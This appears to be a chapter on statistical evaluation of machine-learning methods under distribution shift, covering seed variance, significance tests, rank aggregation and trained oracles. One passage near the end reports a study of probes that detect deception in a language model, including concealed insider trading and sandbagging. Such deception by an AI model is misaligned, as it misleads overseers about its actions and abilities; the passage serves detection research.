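- *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared ways of shrinking language models in eight settings with five seeds each. In five settings, at least two seeds disagreed about the winner. The five-seed averages were steadier. When the seeds and test items were resampled, the order changed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight settings.
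- *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes a difference that was significant for a fixed set of five seeds but no longer significant once the interval included the variance between seeds. The paper calculates that eight seeds would have restored significance.

These results don't show that five or eight seeds are enough in general. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* says so, and notes that resampling five seeds reveals little about seeds outside the five. The number needed depends on the ratio of the gap to the spread, as the formula for n shows.

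### Tests for two methods

If each method has its own independent seeds, the usual choice is Welch's t-test, which does not assume that the two methods vary equally. It divides the difference in means by its estimated standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

The result is compared with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are

( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )² / ( (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) )

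Fewer runs mean fewer degrees of freedom and a higher threshold for t. In Dong and colleagues' multimodal benchmark, the best method's lead over ERM gives t ≈ 1.7 with three seeds per method, below the threshold of about 2.8. When they replaced the networks with transformers, the same method fell 0.9 points behind ERM.

A difference between two sets of runs can be statistically significant by chance. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran the same reinforcement-learning program on two sets of five seeds, as if comparing two algorithms. The 95% confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and Welch's test gave p = 0.031. To see how often this happens, they repeatedly divided the runs of one algorithm into two groups and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test wrongly found one slightly more than 5% of the time. A test that resampled the runs to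 get a confidence interval wrongly found one about 10% of the time, and they advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

A permutation test does not assume that scores are normally distributed. If the methods do not differ, the labels on the runs are arbitrary, so the test reassigns them in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. The smallest two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so even a very large gap cannot be significant at the 5% level. Four runs per method lower the minimum to 0.029, and five lower it to 0.008.

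Pairing can make a comparison more precise, as it does with shared test items. Here both methods use the same random split of the data in each repetition, so that luck with the split largely cancels. The standard deviation of a single difference is

√( σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ )

where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores. In the earlier example, ρ = 0.5 would reduce the requirement from 63 runs per method to about 32. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing by data split for this reason. Using the same seed number is not enough if it only fixes the initial weights. Jordan's experiments suggest that luck with the weights is specific to a particular network and training run, so two different methods probably do not share it, and ρ would be close to zero.

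Pairing also reduces the number of possible permutations, because the test can only swap the two labels within each pair. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25 with three pairs and 0.125 with four, and a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) uses four matched seeds and states that its intervals describe those four runs and should not be read as significance tests. It also plots every seed's result.

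Rai and Kurmi get more pairs by pooling results from four training methods. They compare each method with and without their penalty on three matched seeds, which gives 12 differences per dataset, and report a significant improvement. This is good evidence that the penalty helped these four methods. But the three differences for one method are likely to be similar, so the effective sample size for judging whether the penalty helps training methods in general is closer to four than to 12.

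A short pilot can show how many pairs a study needs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running about ten seeds, calculating the standard deviation s of the paired differences, and choosing the smallest improvement Δ worth detecting. The formula for n then gives the number of pairs, with s² in place of σ₁² + σ₂². Small pilots can easily underestimate the standard deviation. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a pilot of five runs that underestimates it by 40% leads to a study with 7 seeds when it needs 17. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more seeds in the study than the formula gives.

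Checking whether ± ranges overlap is a poor substitute for any of these tests. Suppose two methods have the same spread and many seeds. If the ± is one standard error, the ranges just touch when the difference between the methods is 1.4 times its own standard error, and equally good methods differ by at least that much about 16% of the time. If the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, they just touch when the difference is 2.8 times its standard error, and equally good methods differ by at least that much about 0.6% of the time. A gap between standard-error ranges is therefore weak evidence of a difference, while 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. The ranges also don't account for pairing, so they look the same whether or not luck with the data split cancels out between the methods.

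A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter, since even a tiny gap becomes significant with enough seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues propose reporting the probability of improvement, the share of paired runs in which method A beats method B. They call A better if the confidence interval for this share lies entirely above 50% and its upper end exceeds 75%. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, a share of 75% corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations. The 1-point gap in the earlier example gives only 64%, so it would not count as a meaningful improvement on this scale, although it might matter to someone who deploys the method millions of times.

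In simulations based on five tasks, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and wrongly declared a winner about 10% of the time. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a lead as large as a typical published improvement missed about 90%. A rule based on the probability of improvement missed about 30% and wrongly declared a winner about 5% of the time.

### Tests for many methods

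Comparing eight methods with ERM gives eight chances of a false improvement. If the tests were independent and none of the methods were better than ERM, there would be a 34% chance that at least one test was significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.6% here. In the example with a 1-point gap, this raises the requirement from 63 seeds per method to about 100. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It applies the full correction only to the smallest p-value, reduces the divisor by one for each p-value after that, and stops at the first that isn't significant.

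When the comparison covers several datasets, many researchers use the Friedman test, which works with ranks. It ranks the K methods on each of D datasets and averages each method's ranks to get Rⱼ. If the methods were equally good, the averages would be similar, and

χ² = 12D/(K(K + 1)) · ( Σ Rⱼ² − K(K + 1)²/4 )

would be small. If it is large, the Nemenyi test compares each pair of methods by dividing the difference in their average ranks by √(K(K + 1)/(6D)), with a threshold that allows for all the pairs.

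In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure to methods that discourage image classifiers from relying on texture, such as fur or brushstrokes, instead of shape. They trained ERM and seven such methods ten times each and tested them on ten datasets, including silhouettes, sketches and images with conflicting shape and texture. Iman and Davenport's refinement of the Friedman test clearly rejected the hypothesis that all eight were equal, but none of the seven was significantly better than ERM. The closest had p = 0.053 across all ten datasets, and p = 0.24 without three datasets that resembled some methods' training images.

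That result is weaker evidence against the seven methods than it sounds. One of them, Debiased, had a higher mean than ERM on all seven remaining datasets. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, it scored 28.9% and ERM 22.2%, a difference of about 15 standard errors over the ten runs. The Nemenyi test ignores the size of such differences because it uses only ranks, and it counts each dataset, not each run, as one observation. With eight methods and seven datasets, two average ranks have to differ by about 4.0 to be significant, and the best-ranked method was 3.1 ranks ahead of ERM. Running more seeds would hardly have helped the test detect a difference, though adding datasets could have.

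The test also corrects for all 28 pairs of methods, although only the seven comparisons with ERM matter here. Correcting for seven lowers the smallest p-value from 0.24 to about 0.13, which still isn't significant. Kalischek and colleagues warn that a non-significant difference does not prove two methods equal and may only reflect too few observations.

More datasets also give stronger evidence only if they are reasonably independent. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) compares three methods for outlining organs in medical scans over 14 experiments, using an overall test followed by pairwise ones. These experiments are combinations of a smaller number of abdominal and cardiac datasets, so a method that happens to suit one dataset can do well in several experiments. Its advantage then looks more widely replicated than it is.

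## Combining several shifted test sets into one ranking

A comparison on several targets gives each method several scores, and the rule for combining them can determine which method ranks first. The table below shows invented accuracies, in per cent, for three methods on four targets.

| Method | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 68 | 56 |
| B | 91 | 79 | 69 | 45 |
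| C | 80 | 74 | 66 | 60 |

Five summaries of these scores put the methods in three different orders, and each method wins at least once.

| Summary | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73 | 71 | 70 | A, B, C |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | B, A, C |
| Worst target | 56 | 45 | 60 | C, A, B |
| Interquartile mean | 73 | 74 | 70 | B, A, C |
| Mean minus standard deviation across targets | 58.5 | 51.5 | 61.2 | C, A, B |

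### What each summary assumes

The plain average gives a point of accuracy equal weight on every target, so A's 11-point lead over B on target 4 outweighs its three one-point deficits. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, objects that scores from unrelated tasks may not be comparable and that one extreme result can dominate an average. This objection applies less to related problems, such as data on one disease from several institutions, so averaging over hospitals is easier to defend than DomainBed's overall average.

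The ranking by average score also depends on how the tasks are scaled and weighted. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined VTAB, which fine-tunes pretrained image models for 19 tasks. The model Sup-Rotation-100% had an average accuracy of 68.0, compared with 67.6 for Sup-Exemplar-100%. Rescaling each task's scores to run from the lowest to the highest observed put Sup-Exemplar-100% ahead, 89.5 to 88.4. Another model, Rotation, ranked sixth on average accuracy but first when tasks such as judging an object's orientation got most of the weight.

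Average rank avoids comparing accuracy points between targets, but it counts a one-point win as much as an 11-point win. Among the six models with the highest average accuracy on VTAB, Rotation placed sixth by average accuracy but third by average rank.

Ranking by the worst target makes sense if good results elsewhere could not make up for the harm from one failure. In the example, every method does worst on target 4, so this ranking ignores the other three targets and depends entirely on how accurately target 4 measures each method.

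The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. With four scores, this is the same as the median. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend it for programs that learn to play video games, where one game can dominate the average. Two programs scored more than 50 on a single Atari game, where an average human would score 1 on the same scale. They pool the runs from all games before trimming. If B had three runs on each target, with scores close to those in the table, trimming would remove all three runs on target 4, even though B's failure there may be the most important result under distribution shift.

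### Why the spread across targets mostly reflects their difficulty

Subtracting a standard deviation across seeds penalises unstable training, but subtracting one across targets can penalise a method simply because some targets are harder than others. The three methods average 87.0, 77.0, 67.7 and 53.7 on the four targets. A method with those scores would have a standard deviation of 14.2, almost the same as A's 14.5, so most of A's spread comes from the targets' unequal difficulty.

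The penalty can also fall when a method does worse on easy targets. C has the smallest spread largely because it scores 10 points below A on target 1. As with seeds, an unusually good result can lower the score.

A model's score can vary much more between test sets than within one. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four language models on the same question-answering task in 12 languages. The models' scores had standard deviations of 5.1 to 12.0 points between languages. Within a language, the average standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.8 points between repeated sets of answers and 0.6 to 1.2 points between resampled sets of questions.

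The choice of summary statistic again affected the ranking. When Sälevä and colleagues used the arithmetic mean, two of the models, Clarus-7B and gemma2-9B, finished in one order in about 76% of simulated repetitions. With the geometric mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, the two models finished in the opposite order in about 95%.

As with test items, much of the targets' difficulty cancels when one method's score is subtracted from the other's. A's score minus B's is −1, −1, −1 and +11 points on the four targets. These differences have a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with 14.5 for A's scores and 19.5 for B's. The spread of the differences is the relevant one for judging whether A's advantage would carry over to other targets.

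### These targets or new ones

Saying that A is better than B on these four targets is a much weaker claim than saying that A is likely to be better on a new shift. For the weaker claim, the targets are fixed, and only the measurement of each score is uncertain. Suppose each method has R separate training runs for each of K targets, and the difference between one run of A and one of B on the same target has a standard deviation of σ_W. Leaving aside the error from test items, the standard error of A's average lead is

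σ_W/√(K·R)

A claim about new shifts treats the targets as a sample. If the true difference between the methods varies from target to target with a standard deviation of σ_B, the standard error becomes

√( σ_B²/K + σ_W²/(K·R) )

Adding seeds shrinks only the σ_W term, so researchers can shrink the σ_B term only by adding targets. This is why Demšar uses the number of datasets as the sample size, not the number of training runs or test items.

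The calculation does not require separate estimates of the two variances. Average the runs on each target, take the difference between the methods, and divide the standard deviation of the K differences by √K. The result includes the errors from targets, seeds and test items. In the example, it is 6.0/√4 = 3.0 points. If σ_W is 2 points and each score averages three runs, the formulas give the following standard errors in points:

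| Claim | 4 targets, 3 seeds | 4 targets, 30 seeds | 16 targets, 3 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better on these targets | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| A is better on average over new shifts | 3.00 | 2.95 | 1.50 |

With four targets and three seeds, A's average lead over B is 2 points. This is 3.5 times its standard error when comparing the methods on these targets only, but 0.7 times when generalising to new shifts, where the 95% interval runs from about −7.5 to 11.5 points. A beats B on only one of the four targets, so even a clear average lead would not mean that A usually wins.

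The variation between targets does not always matter this much. In DomainBed's first release, CORAL beat ERM by 0.3 points on PACS and 1.1 on Office-Home, but trailed it by 0.8 on TerraIncognita. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.95 points, and the printed standard errors alone would produce about 0.7. When two methods perform similarly, variation between repetitions can explain much of how their difference changes from one dataset to another.

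Both formulas assume that errors on different targets are independent. If researchers test the same runs on every target, a lucky run may raise several scores at once, and adding targets will not average out that effect. Holding out each domain in turn also creates dependence, because the training sets overlap. Benchmark developers also do not draw their targets at random from all possible shifts, so the standard error can at best describe shifts similar to those in the benchmark.

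### Resampling targets and seeds

A two-level bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling targets and seeds, as Sellam and colleagues did with test items and seeds. It also works for summaries without a simple formula, such as the interquartile mean:

1. Draw K targets with replacement from the K in the benchmark, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn target, draw R runs of each method with replacement. If the same runs face every target, draw them once and use them throughout.
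3. Calculate the summary for each method and record the difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the recorded differences estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives an interval.

Agarwal and colleagues skip the first step and resample only the runs within each task, so their intervals apply only to the tasks in the benchmark. Longjohn and colleagues resample only the test items, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing other tasks or retraining the models. Their 95% interval for Sup-Rotation-100%'s lead in average accuracy, adjusted for three comparisons, runs from −0.1 to 0.8 points, so the lead is uncertain even on those 19 tasks.

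Sälevä and colleagues tested how resampling the datasets changes the standard errors of models' average scores. They used 61 datasets in 51 languages for finding names in text, and three models, each trained in two ways. With the datasets fixed, the standard errors were mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 points. When they also resampled the datasets, every standard error was at least 0.5 points and many were much larger.

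The ranking changed less than those errors might suggest, because much of the difference in difficulty between datasets again cancels when models are compared. The leading model, Glot500 trained on all the datasets together, beat XLM-R trained the same way by 0.79 points and came first in 99% of the resamples. With ten datasets drawn from the 61, however, the lead was only 1.2 times the lead's standard error.

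The bootstrap works poorly with very few targets. In the invented example, ignoring seeds, B leads in a resample only if all four draws miss target 4, which happens with probability (3/4)⁴, or 32%. The 95% bootstrap interval for A's lead runs from −1 to 8 points, much narrower than the t interval of −7.5 to 11.5. No resample can include a target on which B wins by more than one point, because the benchmark has none. A plot of the four differences would be more informative than either interval.

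### When the order changes with the target

Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, studied how well a ranking on one dataset predicts the ranking on others. They trained 11 pretrained image networks on Kvasir-Capsule, a dataset from a Norwegian hospital, to recognise findings in video from capsule cameras that patients swallow. They compared the networks on held-out Kvasir videos, the Galar dataset from two sites in Germany, and the Capsule Vision 2024 test set from a hospital in Delhi. They scored each network by macro F1, which accounts for both missed findings and false alarms and weights the eight classes equally.

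| Network | Rank on Kvasir | Rank on Capsule Vision | Rank on Galar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| FocalNet-Base | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Across all 11 networks, the rank correlation with Kvasir was 0.70 for Galar but only 0.19 for Capsule Vision (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation between the two shifted targets was 0.26. Someone who tested only on Galar would have concluded that the Kvasir ranking transfers fairly well.

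To judge how much of this could be chance, Hanson and Jha trained two of the networks with three seeds each. The standard deviations were between 0.006 and 0.012, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. Swin-B's score fell from 0.312 on Kvasir to 0.190 on Capsule Vision, a drop about ten times the largest standard deviation. But Capsule Vision may be harder for every network, so the drop does not show that the ranking changed for reasons other than chance.

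The correlations are also uncertain. With 11 networks, the correlation of 0.19 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.7, and the correlation of 0.70 has one of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Even the two halves of Kvasir had a correlation of only 0.57. Some networks scored so similarly that a new seed could easily reverse their order.

A second set of models provides better evidence that the choice of test set can matter more than the seed. After training on Capsule Vision data, one version of Swin-B beat one version of CAFormer, another network, by 0.074 on the Capsule Vision test set but lost to it by 0.036 on Galar. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.012, each difference has a standard error of 0.017, so seeds alone are unlikely to explain the reversal. However, this pair is one of the most extreme of the 55 pairs.

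An older and much larger study found that the best method depends on the kind of shift as well as the dataset. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. They created three kinds of shift:

- In a spurious correlation, a feature such as colour goes together with the label in the training data but not in the test data.
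- In low-data drift, some values of a feature are rare in training but common in testing.
- In an unseen data shift, some values, such as a particular hospital, do not occur in training at all.

Averaged over datasets, CycleGAN, which generates altered versions of the training images, did best under spurious correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift and was among the best methods for unseen data. But on the hospital images, pretraining did worse than altering the training images by fixed rules and worse than DANN, which is designed to make features independent of the hospital.

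How well a method generalises also depends on the task. On a dataset of simple coloured shapes, all methods generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when predicting colour, but not to unseen colours when predicting shape. These results are for 2021 models, and the best methods may differ for newer ones. The broader pattern also appears in language models, where no method wins on every shift in the GENIES benchmark.

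### Reversals inside one test set

A single shifted test set also mixes different kinds of items, so its average can hide the same reversals. Models with higher accuracy on the source usually have higher accuracy on the target. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for subsets of the target where models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy.

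The OODSelect procedure trains hundreds or thousands of different models on the source and records which target items each one gets right. It then searches for a subset of a chosen size that makes the correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible. It checks the result by calculating the correlation on models not used in the search.

| Dataset | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 | Approximate share of the target |
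|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 images | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 25,000 comments | 50% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 patches | 40% |
| TerraIncognita | 1,500 photographs | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 250 sketches | 6% |

The correlation was −0.60 on the X-ray subset and 0.86 on the full target. This can happen if models with higher source accuracy do slightly worse on most images but much better on the rest, just as A beats B on average while losing on three of the four targets. A ranking by average accuracy would then place these models higher, even though they do worse on most of the test set.

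The search looks for such subsets, so finding one is less surprising than it would be in a random sample. Chance and ordinary difficulty are unlikely explanations, because random subsets kept the strong positive correlation and the items that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The pattern was weaker but still present when the search and the check used different families of networks. However, the check used new models on the same items, so it does not show how common such items would be in a new sample.

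Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious correlations, meaning features that help on the source and hurt on part of the target. These features are mostly unknown. The X-ray subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, but most of the other datasets lack the records needed for a similar comparison.

### How other methods affect an average rank

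Papers that compare many methods often present average ranks in Demšar's critical difference diagram. The diagram marks each method's average rank on a line, and a bar joins methods that do not differ significantly. Originally, this meant that their average ranks differed by less than the Nemenyi test's threshold. According to *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026), significance tests typically settle the order of only some pairs of methods.

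Another weakness of average ranks is that the order of two methods can depend on which others are included. Suppose the comparison adds three weaker versions of A, which score 1, 2 and 3 points lower than A on every target. B still comes first on the first three targets, but on target 4 it falls from third to sixth. Its average rank goes from 1.5 to 2.25 while A's stays at 2.0, so A overtakes B although neither method's accuracy has changed.

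Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, found such a reversal in published results for time series classifiers on 108 datasets. Replacing one competitor, ResNet, with another, STSF, moved DrCIF from behind InceptionTime to ahead of it and made the difference between the two statistically significant. The choice of competitors can affect a ranking without anyone intending it, since papers often include weaker versions of a new method to show what each component contributes.

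The Nemenyi test has the same problem, because it uses average ranks. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, constructed two methods that each beat the other by 30 points on ten of 20 datasets. The two are tied when compared alone, but adding three other methods makes them significantly different. Using real results on 54 datasets, Benavoli and colleagues also compared two versions of naive Bayes, a simple classifier, alongside every pair from five other methods. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten pairs.

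They recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the results of the two methods being compared. It ranks their differences by size, ignoring the sign, then compares the sum of the ranks for one method's wins with the sum for the other's. For the two versions of naive Bayes, p is 0.0002 whichever other methods are included. A correction for multiple comparisons can still make the conclusion depend on the other methods, as it did when DrCIF and InceptionTime were compared using the Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction.

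Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues therefore propose a matrix of pairwise comparisons, with the methods ordered by a measure that does not depend on the other methods, such as average accuracy. The entry for A and B could give A's average lead of 2 points and its one win and three losses. Adding weaker versions of A would not change this entry.

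## Models trained on the test distribution as a ceiling

Comparing methods only with one another does not show how much better any of them could do on the target. A method may score 70% because it handles the shift badly, or because the target's images are too blurred for any method to do much better. A trained oracle helps to separate these cases because its score estimates the best result the compared methods could achieve.

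### Building the oracle

Building a trained oracle takes four steps:

1. Split the labelled target data at random into a training part and a test part. If the data come in clusters, such as patches from one patient, keep each cluster in a single part.
2. Train a model on the training part, with the same kind of network and the same amount of tuning as the compared methods.
3. Score this model on the test part.
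4. Score the source-trained models on the same test part.

The oracle gap is the oracle's score minus a method's score. Both scores come from the same items, so the paired standard error applies to the gap. Researchers use several variants of the oracle, which differ in their training data and in how much of the model is retrained.

| Oracle | What it trains on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | The training part of the target | Target data are often scarce |
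| Pooled | Source and target data together | One model has to fit both distributions |
| Small sample | A few labelled target examples, usually added to a source-trained model | The score depends heavily on how many there are |
| Linear probe | Target labels, but only the last layer of a source-trained network changes | It cannot use features the network never learned |

The GENIES benchmark for language models follows the same idea when it tunes a model on the target to measure its capability there.

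### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Let S be a source-trained model's score on new source data, T its score on the target, and O the oracle's score on the target. The drop then splits into two parts:

S − T = (S − O) + (O − T)

The gap between source accuracy and oracle accuracy is due to the difficulty of the target, and the gap between oracle accuracy and the model's target accuracy is due to the shift. If a model scores 90% on the source and 70% on the target, and the oracle scores 78% on the target, then 12 of the 20 points lost are due to target difficulty and 8 to the shift. A method that handled the shift perfectly would gain about 8 points.

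The total drop does not depend on the oracle's score O, so an error in O only moves points between difficulty and shift. If a better-trained oracle reached 82%, the same drop would split into 8 points of difficulty and 12 of shift. The difficulty part can also be negative, which means the target is easier than the source.

Another way to split a drop keeps the model fixed and needs no oracle. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts employment from demographic data, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. The two states may have different kinds of people, or similar people may have different chances of employment. In the notation of *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which also looks for subgroups with especially large losses, the increase in average loss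 ℓ is

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

E₀ is the average over the source, and E₁ is the average over the target. Z₀ and Z₁ are the model's expected losses on a given input when its label follows the source's pattern and the target's, respectively. The first term is the effect of different inputs, and the second is the effect of a different relationship between inputs and labels. This split helps explain why a model got worse, but not how much retraining would recover. If the target's labels are only noisier, the second term is large, but an oracle would do no better, so the loss counts as target difficulty in the oracle's split.

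### The in-distribution baselines in WILDS

Koh and colleagues wanted the WILDS datasets to have shifts that hurt performance, so they needed a score to compare against. They argue that this score should come from the target distribution. Ideally, they would have trained a model on target data alone, but a fair comparison needs as many target examples as source examples, and no dataset had enough.

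Instead, they used a pooled oracle where they could. They moved part of the target data into the training set and removed the same number of source examples to keep its size the same. For the other datasets they used weaker baselines. The table gives their results for ERM, in per cent except for PovertyMap.

| Dataset and task | Baseline | Baseline score | Score under shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
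| RxRx1, genetic treatments of cells | Pooled oracle | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| GlobalWheat, wheat heads in photographs | Pooled oracle | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| FMoW, land use in satellite images | Pooled oracle | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap, wealth from satellite images | Pooled oracle | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| iWildCam, animal species | New source data | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17, tumours | New source data | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
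| Py150, code completion | New source data | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, properties of molecules | Random split of all data | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Average instead of worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Amazon, review ratings | Average instead of 10th-percentile user | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |

Only the first four gaps are oracle gaps. For iWildCam and Py150, performance on new source data is a reasonable substitute for an oracle's. Koh and colleagues divided the many cameras and code repositories in these datasets at random, so source and target should be about equally hard. The hospital dataset has only five hospitals, and they chose the one whose patches looked most distinct as the target. Its 22.9-point gap may therefore be partly due to the target hospital being harder.

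Two of the datasets also have a source score, which allows the full split:

| Dataset | Source | Target | Oracle | Target difficulty | Cost of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 77.1 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| RxRx1 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 39.8 | −3.9 | 9.9 |

About half of the drop on wheat remained even when the training set included target data. On RxRx1, the target data was easier than the source data because it had slightly less of a rare cell type on which models do badly. A comparison with source data alone would therefore have put the drop caused by the shift at 6.0 points instead of 9.9.

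The oracle gap also varied widely within the wheat target, which combines 21 recording sessions. In one Kansas session, accuracy was 48.9% without target data and 73.3% with it. In an Arizona session, the two scores were 16.0% and 34.7%. The Arizona photographs were difficult even for the oracle because they have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat. In a Canadian session, the scores were 77.1% and 78.3%, so a better method could gain almost nothing.

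Koh and colleagues rejected some datasets because comparison with an oracle showed that the shift did not reduce performance. In one, the task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped by the New York police had a weapon. With the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, 36.2% of the white pedestrians flagged by the model had one, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians gave 13.1%, so the disparity did not come from a lack of training data about them. An oracle sets a ceiling only for models with the same inputs, and Koh and colleagues suggest that better predictions might need information that the police forms do not record.

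### When ordinary training reaches the ceiling

A dataset with a small oracle gap can be useless for ranking methods by how they handle shift. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, found this in one of their two medical datasets. They compared ERM and seven specialised methods with two oracles. They trained OracleID only on target data and OracleMerged on data from all hospitals or regions, including the target.

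The first dataset, eICU, holds records from American intensive-care units. The models used the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, and the target region was the South. The second dataset combines four collections of chest X-rays, and the target was the only collection from outside the United States. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows means and standard deviations over five repetitions of the whole hyperparameter search.

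| Task | OracleID | OracleMerged | ERM | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death in hospital | 0.852 ± 0.009 | 0.878 ± 0.010 | 0.879 ± 0.015 | 0.876 ± 0.013 |
| X-rays, eight findings | 0.894 ± 0.006 | 0.900 ± 0.004 | 0.862 ± 0.007 | 0.857 ± 0.019 |
| X-rays, pneumonia only | 0.841 ± 0.022 | 0.812 ± 0.020 | 0.718 ± 0.053 | 0.756 ± 0.007 |

The shift lowers performance on the X-rays. For pneumonia, ERM is 0.123 below OracleID, a gap of nearly five standard errors, and even the best specialised method is 0.085 below OracleID. On eICU, however, ERM matched the pooled oracle without any data from the South.

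On eICU, the specialised methods score between 0.856 and 0.876, all below ERM. The oracles show that there was hardly any shift to handle, so ERM's lead is not evidence that it handles shift best. Making the specialised penalties stronger mostly lowered the scores, which suggests that the ranking reflects how much each method hurts performance when it isn't needed. Zhang and colleagues warn against judging the methods on this version of the data.

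### Finding which part of the model fails

An oracle that retrains only part of a model can help locate the failure. A neural network turns an input into features, and its last layer weights them to make a prediction. The network may not have learned the features that matter on the target distribution, or it may have learned them but weighted them badly.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, trained networks with ERM on source data from DomainBed's datasets, froze the features, and refitted the last layer on source and target data together. The refit used different target examples from the test. This linear probe beat the best methods of the time by about 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to an oracle that retrained the whole network, although on a few targets it was about 5 points behind.

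Linear probes did badly on the features the network had before its training on the source, so that training must have created the useful ones. This counts against the explanation that probes succeed simply because a large network has so many features that some combination always works. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the main problem lies in the last layer. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) challenges this as a general rule and argues that ERM learns useful features only weakly when misleading ones dominate the source data. In that case, a linear probe would underestimate what a fully retrained network could do.

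In a more recent example, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell deceptive answers from honest ones, in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. The source was a set of role-playing scenarios. Of the three targets, two involve concealed insider trading and one involves sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

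The source-trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.874 on the insider-trading target Confirm, 0.706 on the insider-trading target Report and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the targets reached 0.936 on Confirm, 0.950 on Report and 0.869 on sandbagging. The gap is therefore about 0.06 on Confirm, 0.24 on Report and 0.26 on sandbagging.

These oracles used only the 100 directions along which the source activations varied most, while the source-trained probes used the full activations. The source-trained probes therefore had the information needed to separate the answers but learned the wrong direction.

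A further experiment supports this explanation. Yoo and Skapars used target labels to select an average of 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, but fitted the probe's weights only on the source. They then tested the probe on target examples not used in the selection. AUROC rose to 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained fully on the target. Source labels were therefore enough to train a good probe once the misleading directions were removed. The experiments cover one language model and one source dataset, so the explanation may not hold for others.

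### When the oracle scores too low

Zhang and colleagues call their oracles an informal upper bound, and other models can exceed it. On eICU, ERM beat OracleID by 0.027, about 3.5 standard errors, probably because it had more training data. The three source regions have about 18,000 patients, while the South, the test region, has fewer than 11,000. OracleMerged, which trained on all four regions, did as well as ERM.

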